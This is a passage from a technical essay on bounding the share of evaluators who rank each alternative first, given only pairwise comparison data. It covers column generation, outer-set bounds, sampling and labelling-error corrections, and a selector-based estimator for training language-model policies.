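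The last column of the table suggests a different approach. A linear programme always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero variables than equations. For 20 films, some profile with at most 191 different rankings therefore attains the largest possible w_i, and the difficulty is finding those rankings.

*Column generation* starts with a short list of rankings that can reproduce P and adds others as needed. To maximise w_i, we first solve the programme for the rankings on the list. The software also returns a constant c and a weight λ_jk for each pair, which together satisfy

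c + Σ_(j<k) λ_jk P(j≻k) = the current maximum of w_i.

A ranking's total is c plus the weights of all pairs j < k in which it places j above k. Every ranking on the list has a total of at least 1 if it puts i first and at least 0 otherwise. If the same is true of all M! rankings, we can average the totals over any profile that fits P and conclude that w_i never exceeds the current maximum. If some ranking's total is too low, we add that ranking to the list and solve again.

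The lower end of a range works the same way, with the inequality reversed. For film A in the population of 100, each ranking gets one point if it places A above B and another if it places A above C, and then loses one point. The score is 1 if A comes first and at most 0 otherwise, so the average score is at most w_A. This gives w_A ≥ 0.55 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.30, the lower limit found earlier.

Finding a ranking that breaks the rule takes the most computation. We need the ranking that maximises a sum of weights over ordered pairs, with a bonus of one point if i comes first. Without the bonus, this is the *linear ordering problem*, of which Kemeny's rule from the previous section is a special case. We can handle the bonus by solving two problems, one with i fixed in first place and one without the bonus, and taking the better result.

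The linear ordering problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in time polynomial in M unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Doignon and Rexhep use this to explain why the list of facets grows so quickly. With a list of polynomial length, we could solve the ordering problem efficiently as a linear programme.

The hardness matters less for small sets of alternatives. An exact method records the best order for each subset of the M alternatives, which takes about M·2^M steps. For 20 films this is roughly 21 million steps, which an ordinary computer can easily handle, although column generation may have to repeat them many times. For 100 alternatives the exact method is infeasible.

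We can stop early, but the programme for a partial list finds only some of the profiles that fit P, so its range for w_i may be too narrow and understate the uncertainty. If we know that no ranking breaks the rule by more than ε, we can correct for this by adding ε to the current maximum. A quick search that fails to find a better ranking does not establish this bound.

### Fitting one population to the data

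In *RUMs from Head-to-Head Contests*, Almanza, Chierichetti and colleagues (2022) use similar methods, but to find a single distribution over rankings whose pairwise shares are as close as possible to P. They minimise the average absolute error over all pairs, also using a linear programme with one variable per ranking.

Almanza and colleagues give two algorithms. The first, RIPPLE, comes within any chosen margin of the smallest possible average error in polynomial time, because an approximate solution to the ordering problem is enough for this objective. The method behind this guarantee is probably too slow for practical use, so they ran experiments with a second algorithm, RUMRUNNER. It solves the programme for a short list of rankings, uses randomised local search to look for a ranking worth adding, and stops when the search finds none.

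On every election data set tried, RUMRUNNER reproduced P with an average error of at most about 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. For one data set with 35 alternatives, an exact method also proved that no distribution over rankings fits better. The method took less than a minute, and only 28 of the alternatives affected the final check. The same could not be proved for a data set with 100 alternatives.

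These results suggest that real pairwise shares lie in or near the linear ordering polytope, so it will seldom take a large change in the shares to make W(P) non-empty. However, the average error can be small even if a few pairs have large errors, since 100 alternatives have 4,950 pairs. Minimising the largest error would be a stronger test, but Almanza and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard.

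A good fit is much weaker evidence of who likes what. Almanza and colleagues suggest that their fitted rankings divide users into segments, and that the model can predict choices from larger menus. Both uses depend on which of the many fitting distributions the algorithm happens to return. For the population of 100, all three profiles in the first table fit perfectly, but the predicted share choosing A from the full menu is 30% in the first and 55% in the other two. People who like C best make up a quarter of the population in two of the profiles and are absent from the remaining one.

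Their experiments with compressed models illustrate the problem on a larger scale. Two of their methods approximated every data set well using only ten rankings. A population with ten rankings has at most ten different first choices, so in the data set with 100 alternatives, at least 90 would be nobody's first choice in such a model, whatever their true popularity.

The same programme can still produce ranges. When no profile reproduces P exactly, we can find the smallest achievable error, then minimise and maximise each w_i over the profiles that attain it. A later section covers the statistical question of how much extra error to allow when P is itself an estimate.

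## How good is the simple upper bound?

Computing the feasible set W(P) exactly takes a large linear programme, so Kim and colleagues use a simpler limit on each top-choice share. Everyone who ranks film A first also prefers A to B, so w_A cannot exceed P(A≻B). For the same reason, it cannot exceed A's share against any other rival. The smallest of these shares is the *upper bound* u_i:

w_i ≤ u_i, where u_i = min_(j≠i) P(i≻j).

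The formal proof uses the groups from the previous section, where group k contains everyone whose favourite is k. For any rival j,

P(i≻j) = w_i + Σ_(k≠i) w_k P_k(i≻j) ≥ w_i.

All members of group i prefer i to j, so at least a share w_i of the population does. This holds for every rival j, including the one against which i does worst.

In the population of 100, A's worst result is 55%, against B. B's worst is 45%, against A, and C's is 25%, against both rivals. These figures match the upper limits from the exact calculation. Since u_i depends only on an alternative's worst result, the minimax rule, described earlier, picks the alternative with the highest u_i.

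### The outer set

The *outer set* contains every distribution w in which no w_i exceeds u_i, so W(P) always lies inside it. It needs only one bound per alternative. With 20 films, there are 190 pairwise comparisons, and each film's bound is its smallest share in the 19 that include it, whereas the exact network programme has more than ten million variables. The largest combined share that a group of films can have in the outer set is also easy to compute, since it is the sum of their bounds, capped at 100%.

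The outer set also gives lower limits, because the shares must add up to one:

w_i ≥ 1 − Σ_(j≠i) u_j.

Another lower bound on w_i is 1 − Σ_(j≠i) P(j≻i), because anyone who does not rank i first prefers some rival to i. This bound is never better than the one we already have, since u_j is never larger than P(j≻i).

Let U be the sum of all the upper bounds u_i. The range for w_i in the outer set is U − 1 or u_i wide, whichever is smaller. In the population of 100, U is 1.25 and all three ranges are 25 percentage points wide. In the cyclic population from the first section, U is 1, so the outer set contains only the true distribution. If U were below 1, no population of consistent evaluators could have produced the data.

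Kim and colleagues computed the bounds for 20 films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The average u_i was about 0.19, which they take as a sign that the outer set is meaningfully tight. The bounds exclude a great deal, since without any data each film's share could be as high as 100%. But the 20 top-choice shares must average 0.05, so the average bound is nearly four times the average share. Because the bounds add up to about 3.8, the outer set gives no film a lower limit above zero.

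U can rise when some alternatives are nearly identical. Suppose we replace film A in the population of 100 with two cuts, A and A′. Every evaluator ranks them next to each other, and half prefer A to A′. Both cuts then have a bound of 50%, and the bounds for B and C stay at 45% and 25%, so U rises from 1.25 to 1.70. The two cuts together still have 30% of the first places, but the outer set now allows them up to 100%, compared with 55% for the original film.

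The exact feasible set is no better here. A population in which half the evaluators rank A first and half rank A′ first can produce the same pairwise shares, because P does not show that people rank the two cuts next to each other. Language models often give several answers to a prompt that differ only in wording, so the same problem could arise with those answers.

### Cycles below the favourite

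Kim and colleagues show that the outer set would be exact if evaluators could have cyclic preferences among the alternatives below their favourite. Take any w in the outer set. The supporters of i account for w_i of the share P(i≻j), so the remaining P(i≻j) − w_i must come from people whose favourite is neither i nor j. These people make up 1 − w_i − w_j of the population. We can give every group k among them the same pairwise share:

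P_k(i≻j) = (P(i≻j) − w_i) / (1 − w_i − w_j).

This lies between 0 and 1 because w_i ≤ P(i≻j) and w_j ≤ P(j≻i). If w_i and w_j add up to 1, there are no other groups. The weighted average of the groups reproduces P for every pair. But the construction treats each pair separately, so a group's shares may not come from any set of consistent rankings.

Any gap between the outer set and W(P) therefore comes from requiring evaluators to have consistent rankings. The outer set assumes only that each evaluator has a favourite and prefers it to every rival. It would therefore still contain the true distribution if people contradicted themselves about films they care little about, whereas W(P) might not.

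### Three alternatives

With three films, each group has only two films to rank below its favourite. A single pair cannot form a cycle, so the outer set is exact.

We can also check this with the formulas from the previous section, which give the ranking i, j, k a share of

P(j≻k) − w_j.

A profile exists if all six shares of this form are non-negative. That requires w_j ≤ P(j≻k) for every j and every rival k, or equivalently w_j ≤ u_j for every j. The six shares add up to one, because the pairwise shares add up to three and we subtract each w_j twice. They also reproduce the pairwise data. The people who prefer i to j are those who rank i first and those with the ranking k, i, j, so their shares add up to w_i + P(i≻j) − w_i = P(i≻j).

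### A gap with four alternatives

With four films, the outer set can contain distributions that no population could have. Suppose that of 100 evaluators, 40 rank the films A, C, D, B; 30 rank them D, B, A, C; and 30 rank them C, B, A, D.

| | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Preferred to D by | Upper bound u | Ranked first by (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
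| B | 0.60 | – | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The bounds for B, C and D add up to 90%, so the outer set allows any w_A from 10% to 40%, but A has exactly 40% of first places in every population that fits these shares.

Suppose instead that only 10% ranked A first. Then B, C and D would have 30% each. Since 30% prefer D to A, these would all be supporters of D, and everyone else would prefer A to D. Likewise, everyone except C's supporters would prefer A to C, and everyone except B's supporters would prefer both C and D to B. A supporter of C would then prefer A to D and D to B, and therefore A to B. A supporter of D would prefer A to C and C to B, and therefore also A to B. Only B's supporters, 30% of the population, could prefer B to A, but in the data 60% do. The construction from the previous subsection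 reaches 60% by including people whose preferences are cyclic.

The following inequality rules out all the other values below 40%:

w_A ≥ P(A≻C) + P(C≻B) + P(A≻D) + P(D≻B) − P(A≻B) − 2.

We can prove it by checking one evaluator at a time, replacing each P with 1 if the evaluator has that preference and 0 otherwise. The right side must be at most 1 for someone who ranks A first and at most 0 for everyone else.

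- If A is first, the three terms that compare A with a rival are all 1. The right side becomes the number of films among C and D that the evaluator prefers to B, minus 1, which is at most 1.
- If B is above A, the evaluator cannot prefer both A to C and C to B, nor both A to D and D to B. The first four terms add up to at most 2, so the right side is at most 0.
- If A is above B but not first, C or D is above A. The first four terms add up to at most 3, and P(A≻B) becomes 1, so the right side is again at most 0.

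Averaging over the population gives the inequality. For the shares in the table, the right side is 4 × 0.7 − 0.4 − 2 = 0.4.

The other three films can still have any shares up to 30% that add up to 60%. For example, if 40 evaluators rank the films A > C > D > B, 30 rank them C > D > B > A, and 30 rank them B > A > D > C, the pairwise shares are the same, but now B has 30% of first places and D has none. In this example, the outer set is a three-dimensional solid, and W(P) is only the flat face where w_A is 40%.

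Each upper bound is still exact on its own with four films, meaning some population that fits P reaches it. If w_A is below A's share against every rival, then for each rival, someone prefers A to that rival without ranking A first. We can then raise w_A with trades like those in the second section.

- Suppose an evaluator ranks A second, behind B. We find another evaluator who prefers A to B but does not rank A first. They trade their answers on A against B, or all their answers about B if the smaller trade would make one of them inconsistent. The first evaluator now ranks A first.
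- If nobody ranks A second, some evaluators must rank A third with B last, and others must rank A third with C last. One evaluator from each group can trade answers about C in the same way. This moves A up to second place for the evaluator who ranks B last, and the first kind of trade then becomes possible.

These trades leave P unchanged, so we can repeat them until w_A equals u_A.

### A failure with five alternatives

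With five films, even a single film's upper bound can be far too high. Suppose half of the evaluators rank the films B, X, C, A, D and the other half rank them A, X, D, B, C. X is everyone's second choice. All evaluators prefer X to C and to D, half prefer it to A, and half prefer it to B, so u_X is 50%. A and B also have bounds of 50%, while C and D have bounds of zero. The outer set therefore has the same range, 0% to 50%, for A, B and X.

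Nobody ranks X first in any population that fits these shares. Everyone prefers X to C, so anyone who prefers C to A must also prefer X to A. Half the population prefers C to A and half prefers X to A, so the two groups must be the same people. By the same argument, the people who prefer X to B are the people who prefer D to B.

Someone who ranked X first would prefer it to both A and B, and would therefore prefer C to A and D to B. Since everyone prefers A to D and B to C, this person would have to rank C above A, A above D, D above B and B above C, which is a cycle. So w_X is zero. Only A and B can have first places, and neither can have more than half, so each has exactly half. The same reasoning fixes the order of the remaining films within each half. P therefore determines the entire profile, although the outer set leaves half of the first places undetermined.

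The example uses unanimous and evenly split comparisons, but a similar gap remains when the shares are slightly different. For any five alternatives,

w_X ≤ [P(X≻A) − P(C≻A) + P(C≻X)] + [P(X≻B) − P(D≻B) + P(D≻X)] + P(D≻A) + P(C≻B).

We can also check this one evaluator at a time. The first bracket is negative only for someone who prefers C to A, A to X and X to C, which is a cycle. For the same reason, the second bracket cannot be negative. For someone who ranks X first, the right side counts how many of C≻A, A≻D, D≻B and B≻C the person does not hold. This count is at least 1, because all four together form a cycle.

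In the example, the right side is zero. If each of the eight shares on that side changed by up to two percentage points, w_X could be at most 16%, while changes of this size to X's own results would leave u_X at 48% or more. Adding these inequalities can tighten the outer set. For 20 films there are 930,240 of them, and using them all still takes far less work than the exact programme, but they would not close the gap in the four-film example.

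The outer set can be exact even with many alternatives. When evaluators split evenly on every pair of 20 films, for example, W(P) contains every distribution that the outer set allows, namely those in which no film has more than 50% of first places. For the MovieLens films, Kim and colleagues do not compare the outer set with the exact one, so their average bound of 0.19 does not show how much uncertainty the exact set would leave. The outer set can err only by allowing too much. If it limits a film to 25% of first places, the film cannot have more, but a share within that limit may still be impossible.

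### Evaluators and alternatives in a common space

Tatli, Chen and Korlakai Vinayak (2024), in *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, derive related bounds from the spatial model in the second section, in which each person prefers the nearer of two films. Coombs introduced this *ideal point model* in 1950. The films' positions are known, but the people's are not, and no individual's position can be found because each person answers only one question.

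For each pair of films, the points at equal distance from both form a boundary. These boundaries divide the space into regions, and everyone in the same region would give the same answers. Tatli and colleagues ask what share of the population is in each region.

If the films lie on a line, the pairwise shares determine how many people like each film best. Suppose the order is A, B, C. A's supporters are the people to the left of the midpoint between A and B, so w_A = P(A≻B). Similarly, w_C = P(C≻B), and B has the rest. With the pairwise shares from the population of 100, this gives 55% for A, 20% for B and 25% for C. The simple upper bound for B is 45%, more than twice as high, because it doesn't use the order of the films.

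But the answer depends on the order of the films. If A lies between B and C, the same data give 30% for A, 45% for B and 25% for C. Both answers fit the data perfectly and are corners of the feasible triangle from the previous section. The data rule out C in the middle, because everyone who preferred A to C would then also prefer A to B, but 75% prefer A to C and only 55% prefer A to B. An analyst who chose the wrong one of the other two orders would get precise but false percentages.

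In two or more dimensions, the shares in the regions are generally not unique. With T compared pairs in d dimensions, the number of regions can grow in proportion to T^d, but Tatli and colleagues prove that the data provide only T + 1 independent equations. Three films at the corners of a triangle allow all six rankings, so in this case the model is no more restrictive than the ranking model.

Assuming that only a few regions contain anyone does not generally make the answer unique. Even with only two rankings, the trade between two evaluators in the second section replaces one pair with another that produces the same shares. Tatli and colleagues show that the answer is unique if the pairwise shares are extreme enough to rule out some regions and no two mixtures of the remaining regions produce the same shares. The cyclic population from the first section meets this condition because its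 data allow only three rankings.

When the answer is not unique, Tatli and colleagues give upper and lower limits for each region's share of the population. A region cannot contain more people than the side of any boundary it lies on, so its upper limit is the smallest share among those sides. For the lower limit, we take each of these sides and subtract the upper limits of all the other regions on it from its share. The lower limit is the largest result, or zero if all the results are negative.

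We get the bound u_i by drawing only the boundaries that involve film i. The people who rank i first then form a single region, on i's side of every boundary, and its upper limit is u_i. Kim and colleagues instead describe drawing all the boundaries and adding up the limits of the regions where i is the nearest film, which can give a weaker bound. In the population of 100, the limits are 55% for the region A, B, C and 25% for the region A, C, B. Their sum is 80%, but u_A is only 55%.

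Tatli and colleagues call their limits tight and illustrate this with an example of two boundaries, in which two populations reach the limits. With more boundaries, the limits are not always reachable. In four dimensions, we can place five films so that each of the 120 rankings has its own region. For the pairwise shares in the five-film example, the region for the ranking X, A, B, D, C has an upper limit of 50%, but it must contain nobody because nobody can rank X first.

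## What do finite samples and labelling errors do to the estimated set?

Developers do not know P, so they estimate each pairwise share from a limited number of answers, some of which are mistakes. If n people compare i with j, the estimate P̂(i≻j) is the fraction who choose i. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is √(P(1−P)/n). For an evenly split pair, this is five percentage points with 100 answers and half a point with 10,000.

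More answers reduce the sampling error but do not shrink the feasible set. These two kinds of uncertainty need different treatment, and a simple estimate of the bounds gets the sampling error wrong.

### The smallest of several noisy shares

The obvious estimate of the upper bound u_i is the smallest estimated share,

û_i = min_(j≠i) P̂(i≻j).

Each P̂(i≻j) is correct on average, but their minimum over rivals j is too low on average. i's estimated share against its true strongest rival averages u_i. The minimum never exceeds that estimate, and it is lower whenever i's estimated share against another rival is smaller.

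Suppose a film has 19 rivals and the evaluators split evenly between it and each rival, so its true bound is 0.5. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of the 19 estimates is on average 1.84 standard errors below 0.5. Kim and colleagues draw 100,000 comparisons over 190 pairs in their film experiment, or about 526 per pair, at which the lowest estimate averages about 0.46. With 20 comparisons per pair, it averages about 0.29.

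The bias is large only when several rivals are nearly tied for strongest. If 30% of people prefer a film to one rival and at least 50% prefer it to each of the others, 526 answers per pair will almost always identify the strongest rival, and the bias is negligible. The average bound in the film experiment was about 0.19. For a bound of that size, the bias would be only about 0.03 even if all 19 rivals tied, so sampling error explains little of the average.

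A bound that is too low can exclude the true distribution. Suppose half of the evaluators rank the evenly split film first. The estimated outer set allows this only if all 19 estimates are at least 0.5, which happens about once in 500,000 samples. With larger samples, the bound is too low by a smaller amount, but it is still too low almost every time.

The estimated set can also be empty. In the cyclic population from the first section, the three bounds come from three different pairs and add up to exactly 100%. Each estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high, so in about half of all samples the estimated bounds add up to less than 100%, and no distribution satisfies them. The estimated set contains the true distribution only if all three estimates are too high, which happens about one time in eight. Each film has one clearly strongest rival, so these bounds have almost no bias,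 and removing it would not solve the problem.

### Correcting the bounds

Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, study bounds that are the minimum or maximum of several estimated quantities. They add a margin to each estimate before taking the minimum:

û_i(k) = min_(j≠i) [P̂(i≻j) + k·s_ij],

where s_ij is the standard error of P̂(i≻j). The multiplier k depends on how likely we want the corrected bound to be at or above the true one. For that to happen it is enough that no estimate falls more than k standard errors below its true value. With 19 independent rivals, k = 2.78 achieves this 95% of the time and k = 1.80 half of the time. The table gives the average corrected bound for the evenly split film.

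| Answers per pair | No correction | k = 1.80 | k = 2.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 526 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The smaller multiplier gives an estimate that is at or above the true bound at least half of the time, which Chernozhukov and colleagues call half-median-unbiased. They settle for this because Hirano and Porter showed in 2012 that no estimator of such a minimum can be unbiased in general. They also warn that the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data to simulate the sampling error, is not generally reliable for minima.

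If one rival is clearly the strongest, the other 18 cannot affect the minimum, so allowing for them makes the margin unnecessarily wide. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore first use the data to discard rivals that are clearly not the strongest, then choose k for those that remain. If only one remains, k = 1.64 is enough for 95%.

The formula can understate the uncertainty when there are few answers. If a response loses all three of its comparisons with some rival, its estimated share and standard error are both 0, so the margin of error is also 0. An exact binomial calculation shows that three losses are compatible, at the 95% level, with any true share up to 63%.

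To cover the whole distribution w, all the bounds must hold at once. The simplest way is to make the margins wide enough for every pair. For 190 pairs, k = 3.65 keeps all the true shares within k standard errors of their estimates at least 95% of the time, under the normal approximation. We can then return to the linear programme from the third section and let each pairwise share lie anywhere in its interval:

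P̂(i≻j) − k·s_ij ≤ Σ_(r with i above j) x_r ≤ P̂(i≻j) + k·s_ij.

Whenever the intervals contain the true shares, the true profile satisfies these conditions, so the programme has a solution and its range for each w_i includes the true value. The table applies this to the population of 100, where three pairs require k = 2.39, for the case in which the estimates equal the true shares.

| Answers per pair | Favourite is A | Favourite is B | Favourite is C |
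|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8–67% | 0–57% | 0–35% |
| 400 | 19–61% | 9–51% | 0–30% |
| 10,000 | 28–56% | 18–46% | 0–26% |
| Unlimited | 30–55% | 20–45% | 0–25% |

Going from 100 to 10,000 answers per pair cuts the width of A's range from 59 points to 28. More answers could narrow it by at most another three points, so the money would then be better spent on a different kind of question.

These ranges are designed to contain the entire feasible set. A narrower range is possible if we only want to cover the true value of w_A, a problem Guido Imbens and Charles Manski addressed in 2004. If the feasible range is wide, the true value can be near only one end of it, so only an error at that end can exclude it. Each end then needs a multiplier of 1.64 for 95% coverage. If the feasible range is almost a point, an error in either direction can exclude the true value, so the multiplier must be the usual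 1.96. Chernozhukov and colleagues use a slight generalisation of this method.

### Could any population have given these answers?

An empty set may result from sampling error or from evaluators not having consistent rankings. Suppose 72% of evaluators appear to prefer A to B, 72% prefer B to C and 62% prefer C to A. These shares add up to 2.06, but a triangle inequality from the third section limits the sum to 2. With 100 answers per pair, the sum has a standard error of 0.08, so sampling error could easily explain the excess. With 10,000 answers per pair, the excess is more than seven standard errors, and no population of consistent evaluators could plausibly have produced the data.

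With more alternatives there are too many inequalities to check one by one. Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, developed a test that does not need the inequalities. They asked whether household spending at different prices could come from a population of consumers who each maximise a utility function. They reduced this to asking whether the observed choice shares could be a mixture of the choices of finitely many consumer types. For pairwise comparisons the types are the rankings, and Kitamura and Stoye suggest the linear ordering polytope as an application.

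Their statistic measures how far the data are from the nearest mixture:

J = N · min_x Σ_(i≠j) ω_ij [P̂(i≻j) − Σ_(r with i above j) x_r]²,

where N is the total number of answers, the ω_ij are fixed positive weights and the x_r are non-negative. If some profile fits the estimates exactly, J is zero and the data pass.

It is hard to decide how large J must be to count as evidence against consistency. Kitamura and Stoye simulate new samples from a population that satisfies the hypothesis. They start from the mixture nearest to P̂, because P̂ itself may violate the hypothesis. The right threshold also depends on how close the true P is to the edge of the polytope, which we cannot determine precisely from a sample. A population deep inside the polytope almost always gives J = 0, whereas the cyclic population, which is exactly on the edge, gives a positive J about half the time.

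To be safe, they require every type in the simulation to have at least a small share, τ divided by the number of types. If the population is near an edge according to the data, this puts the simulated population on that edge. For rankings, this requirement means spreading a share τ of the population equally over all M! rankings. That share splits evenly on every pair, so this step doesn't require listing the rankings. They suggest τ = √(log n / n), which is about 11% with 526 answers on every pair. They prove that, in large samples, the test wrongly rejects a consistent population no more often than its stated error rate.

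In British household spending data, the estimated shares did not fit any population of rational consumers exactly, but the difference was not statistically significant. An empty estimated set is therefore poor evidence of inconsistency by itself.

Psychologists have applied the same idea to pairwise choices. Many experiments tried to show that people choose in cycles, often by checking whether the majority choices formed a cycle. That can happen even when every person is consistent, as in the cyclic population of films. *Transitivity of preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) instead tested whether a mixture of rankings could produce the choices, and found that it could for many of these experiments. A later study, *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, ran the test separately on each participant, using up to 15 choices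 for each of ten pairs. With 15 choices, the standard error of an even split is 13 percentage points, so the test would detect only large violations.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that people are consistent. With three alternatives, two thirds of all possible combinations of pairwise shares satisfy the triangle inequalities. Suppose half of the evaluators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Every pair then splits evenly, so the data pass the test even though no evaluator is consistent.

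### Wrong answers

Even a person with a firm preference sometimes gives the wrong answer. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* mentions lapses of attention, misread descriptions and pressing the wrong button. Suppose every answer has the same probability e of being the reverse of what the evaluator prefers. Then the share measured with unlimited data is

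P̃(i≻j) = (1 − e)·P(i≻j) + e·P(j≻i) = e + (1 − 2e)·P(i≻j).

An error rate e below one half moves every share towards one half. The strongest rival stays the same, so each bound u_i also moves towards one half, becoming ũ_i = e + (1 − 2e)·u_i. Bounds below one half rise, so they remain valid but exclude less. Only a Condorcet winner can have a bound above one half, and errors lower that bound, possibly below the winner's true share of first places.

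The effect on a policy can be severe. Kim and colleagues propose the *bound-proportional policy*, which gives each alternative the probability u_i divided by the sum of all the bounds; the next section examines the reasons for it. Suppose all evaluators have the same favourite among 20 alternatives. The favourite has a bound of 1, the others have bounds of 0, and the policy always chooses the favourite. If 10% of answers are wrong, the measured bounds are 0.9 for the favourite and 0.1 for each of the others. The policy now chooses the favourite with probability

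0.9 / (0.9 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

The remaining 68% goes to alternatives that nobody ranks first. The favourite's probability falls as the number of alternatives grows, to about 8% with 100 of them. With 20 alternatives, even a 1% error rate lowers the favourite's probability to 84%. Unregularised RLHF and NLHF would still choose the favourite every time, because uniform errors change neither the order of the Borda scores nor any majority.

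If developers know the error rate, they can undo its effect:

P(i≻j) = (P̃(i≻j) − e) / (1 − 2e).

In the example, the correction turns 0.9 back into 1 and 0.1 back into 0, but it also magnifies the sampling error. If the error rate e is 10%, developers need about 1.6 times as many answers for the same precision, and if it is 30%, they need more than six times as many. Errors may also be more common on close pairs than on easy ones, and then each pair needs its own error rate.

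We cannot determine e from P alone. Reversing a random 10% of answers has the same effect on P as reversing the complete rankings of 10% of the evaluators. The distorted shares therefore always match those of some population of consistent people, and no test of consistency can detect the errors. The data only give an upper limit on e, because the corrected shares must also match some population. For the population of 100, the largest possible error rate is 25%, which is the smallest measured share. The table shows the ranges for three assumed error rates, with unlimited data.

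| Assumed error rate | Favourite is A | Favourite is B | Favourite is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30–55% | 20–45% | 0–25% |
| 10% | 38–56% | 25–44% | 0–19% |
| 25% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The ranges narrow as the assumed error rate rises, until the estimate appears exact. But this precision comes from treating every answer in favour of C as a mistake. If the people who chose C really prefer it, a developer who assumes a 25% error rate has removed a quarter of the population from the estimate. Reporting results for several error rates is safer than picking one when the true rate is uncertain.

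Asking the same person the same question twice can help distinguish errors from minority preferences. If preferences stay fixed and each answer is independently wrong with probability e, the two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18% when e is 10%. If there are no errors and 10% of people have the minority preference, the two answers never disagree. But people may also contradict themselves because their preferences vary. In the model that Regenwetter and colleagues tested, each answer comes from a newly drawn ranking. Someone who draws a ranking with A above B 90% of the time will also give contradictory answers 18% of the time, without making any mistakes.

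Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts that model with his own, in which a person's preferences are fixed within a block of trials and random errors account for the variation. Repeated questions can measure the error rate only if preferences stay the same between repetitions, which seems reasonable for answers given a few minutes apart but less so for answers weeks apart.

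### An estimator for language models

A language model can give a practically unlimited number of responses to a prompt, so developers cannot find a response's bound by going through all its rivals. Kim and colleagues train a model to find the strongest rival instead. For a prompt x and a response y, this *selector* gives a probability μ(z | x, y) to each possible rival z. The bound can then be written as

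u(y | x) = min_μ Σ_z P(y≻z | x)·μ(z | x, y).

The sum is smallest when μ puts all its weight on the rival that y does worst against. For film A in the population of 100, the sum is 0.55·μ(B) + 0.75·μ(C), so the best selector always picks B and the bound is 0.55.

Each training record contains a prompt, a winning response y^w and a losing response y^l. Both responses come from a distribution π_d, which in the language-model experiments is the pretrained model. The selector minimises the average over all records of

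μ(y^l | x, y^w) / π_d(y^l | x).

This loss increases when the selector names a rival that the response in question has just beaten. The selector's weights must add up to one, so training moves them towards rivals that the response seldom beats. Dividing by π_d prevents a rival from adding more to the loss just because it appears more often in the data.

The estimated bound combines the selector with the estimated shares:

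û(y | x) = Σ_z P̂(y≻z | x)·μ̂(z | x, y).

In the second phase, Kim and colleagues train the policy to match probabilities proportional to û. They minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They also use a variant that favours alternatives with high bounds, which a later section covers. One network can serve as both selector and policy, with a different input format for each task. Additional penalties keep both close to the pretrained model.

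The selector can make the bound too high or too low. The bound is too high if the selector spreads some weight over weaker rivals, which the penalty encourages. If the penalty were very strong, û would become the average share of evaluators who prefer y to a typical response from the pretrained model. That is close to a Borda score, which this method was meant to replace. If the selector instead picks a rival because of a few chance results and P̂ uses the same results, the bound is too low for the reason given at the start of this section. Developers could prevent this by using half of the answers to choose the rival and the other half to measure the share. No rival's true share is below u, so this estimate is never too low on average.

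### Pairs that nobody compared

When the data contain no comparison between two responses, Kim and colleagues set P̂ to 1/2. This implies that each of the two is ranked first by at most half the population, a limit that no data on the pair support.

Suppose nobody in the population of 100 compared A with B. A and B each have only one known result, 75% against C, so each bound should be 75%. Filling the gap with 1/2 lowers both bounds to 50%. This excludes the population after the trades in the second section, in which 55% rank A first and C's results are unchanged. If A and C were the missing pair instead, the remaining comparisons alone would give the same three bounds as the full data, but filling the gap with 1/2 would lower A's bound from 55% to 50%.

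For the simple bound, we take the minimum only over rivals that evaluators have compared with i. In the linear programme, we leave out the equation for the missing pair. Because each person's ranking is consistent, the other shares may still limit the missing one. For example, if 55% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, at least 30% must prefer A to C.

Missing pairs also affect the selector. Its loss increases only when it picks a rival that has lost to y, so picking a rival that has beaten y every time adds nothing to the loss, and neither does picking one that has never been compared with y. The first kind of rival implies a bound near 0 and the second implies no bound, yet training does not favour either kind. This hardly matters when every pair of films has about 526 answers, but with language models almost every pair of possible responses is missing.

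### One comparison per prompt

For one of their language-model experiments, Kim and colleagues collected a single comparison for each of 52,000 prompts. With one comparison, P̂ is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, whether the population is unanimous or split 51 to 49, so any estimate of the split has to come from other prompts. The network must learn that certain kinds of response, such as simple and technical explanations, recur across prompts and that evaluators divide over them in a similar way.

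It is hard to check whether they do with such data. Suppose that half of the evaluators prefer the simple explanation on every prompt, or that everyone prefers the simple explanation on half of the prompts and the technical one on the rest. With one answer per prompt, the simple explanation wins about half of the comparisons in both cases. If the network cannot predict which half a prompt belongs to, differences between prompts will appear in its estimates as disagreement between people. Asking several evaluators to compare the same pair on some prompts would distinguish the two cases, because in the second case they would all agree.

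The way the policy is trained introduces a further distortion, even if the split is the same on every prompt. Let m be the weight that the selector gives to the other response in the comparison, with the rest on responses that nobody compared. One answer then gives the winner a bound of 1/2 + m/2 and the loser a bound of 1/2 − m/2. (The published formula appears to swap the selector's two arguments in three of four places; these values follow from the definition of û.) Suppose 80% of evaluators prefer the simple explanation on every prompt and the network gives the same answer for all prompts. Minimising the average divergence then averages the logarithms of the bounds, not the bounds themselves. Without the penalties, the odds of the simple explanation become

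((1 + m) / (1 − m))^0.6,

where 0.6 is the difference between the 80% and the 20%. The policy chooses the simple explanation 66% of the time if m is 0.5 and 85% if m is 0.9. As m approaches 1, which should be the ideal selector when there are only two kinds of response, the figure approaches 100%. Combining the answers from similar prompts before calculating the bounds would give 80% in that case, as intended.

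## Which policy should be chosen when only a set is known?

A system that cannot tell its users apart needs a single policy, even when the comparisons are consistent with many distributions of favourites. If developers knew the true distribution, w, they could run a random dictatorship. Without it, they need a policy that does reasonably well for every distribution in the set, and which policy they should choose depends on how they measure the shortfall.

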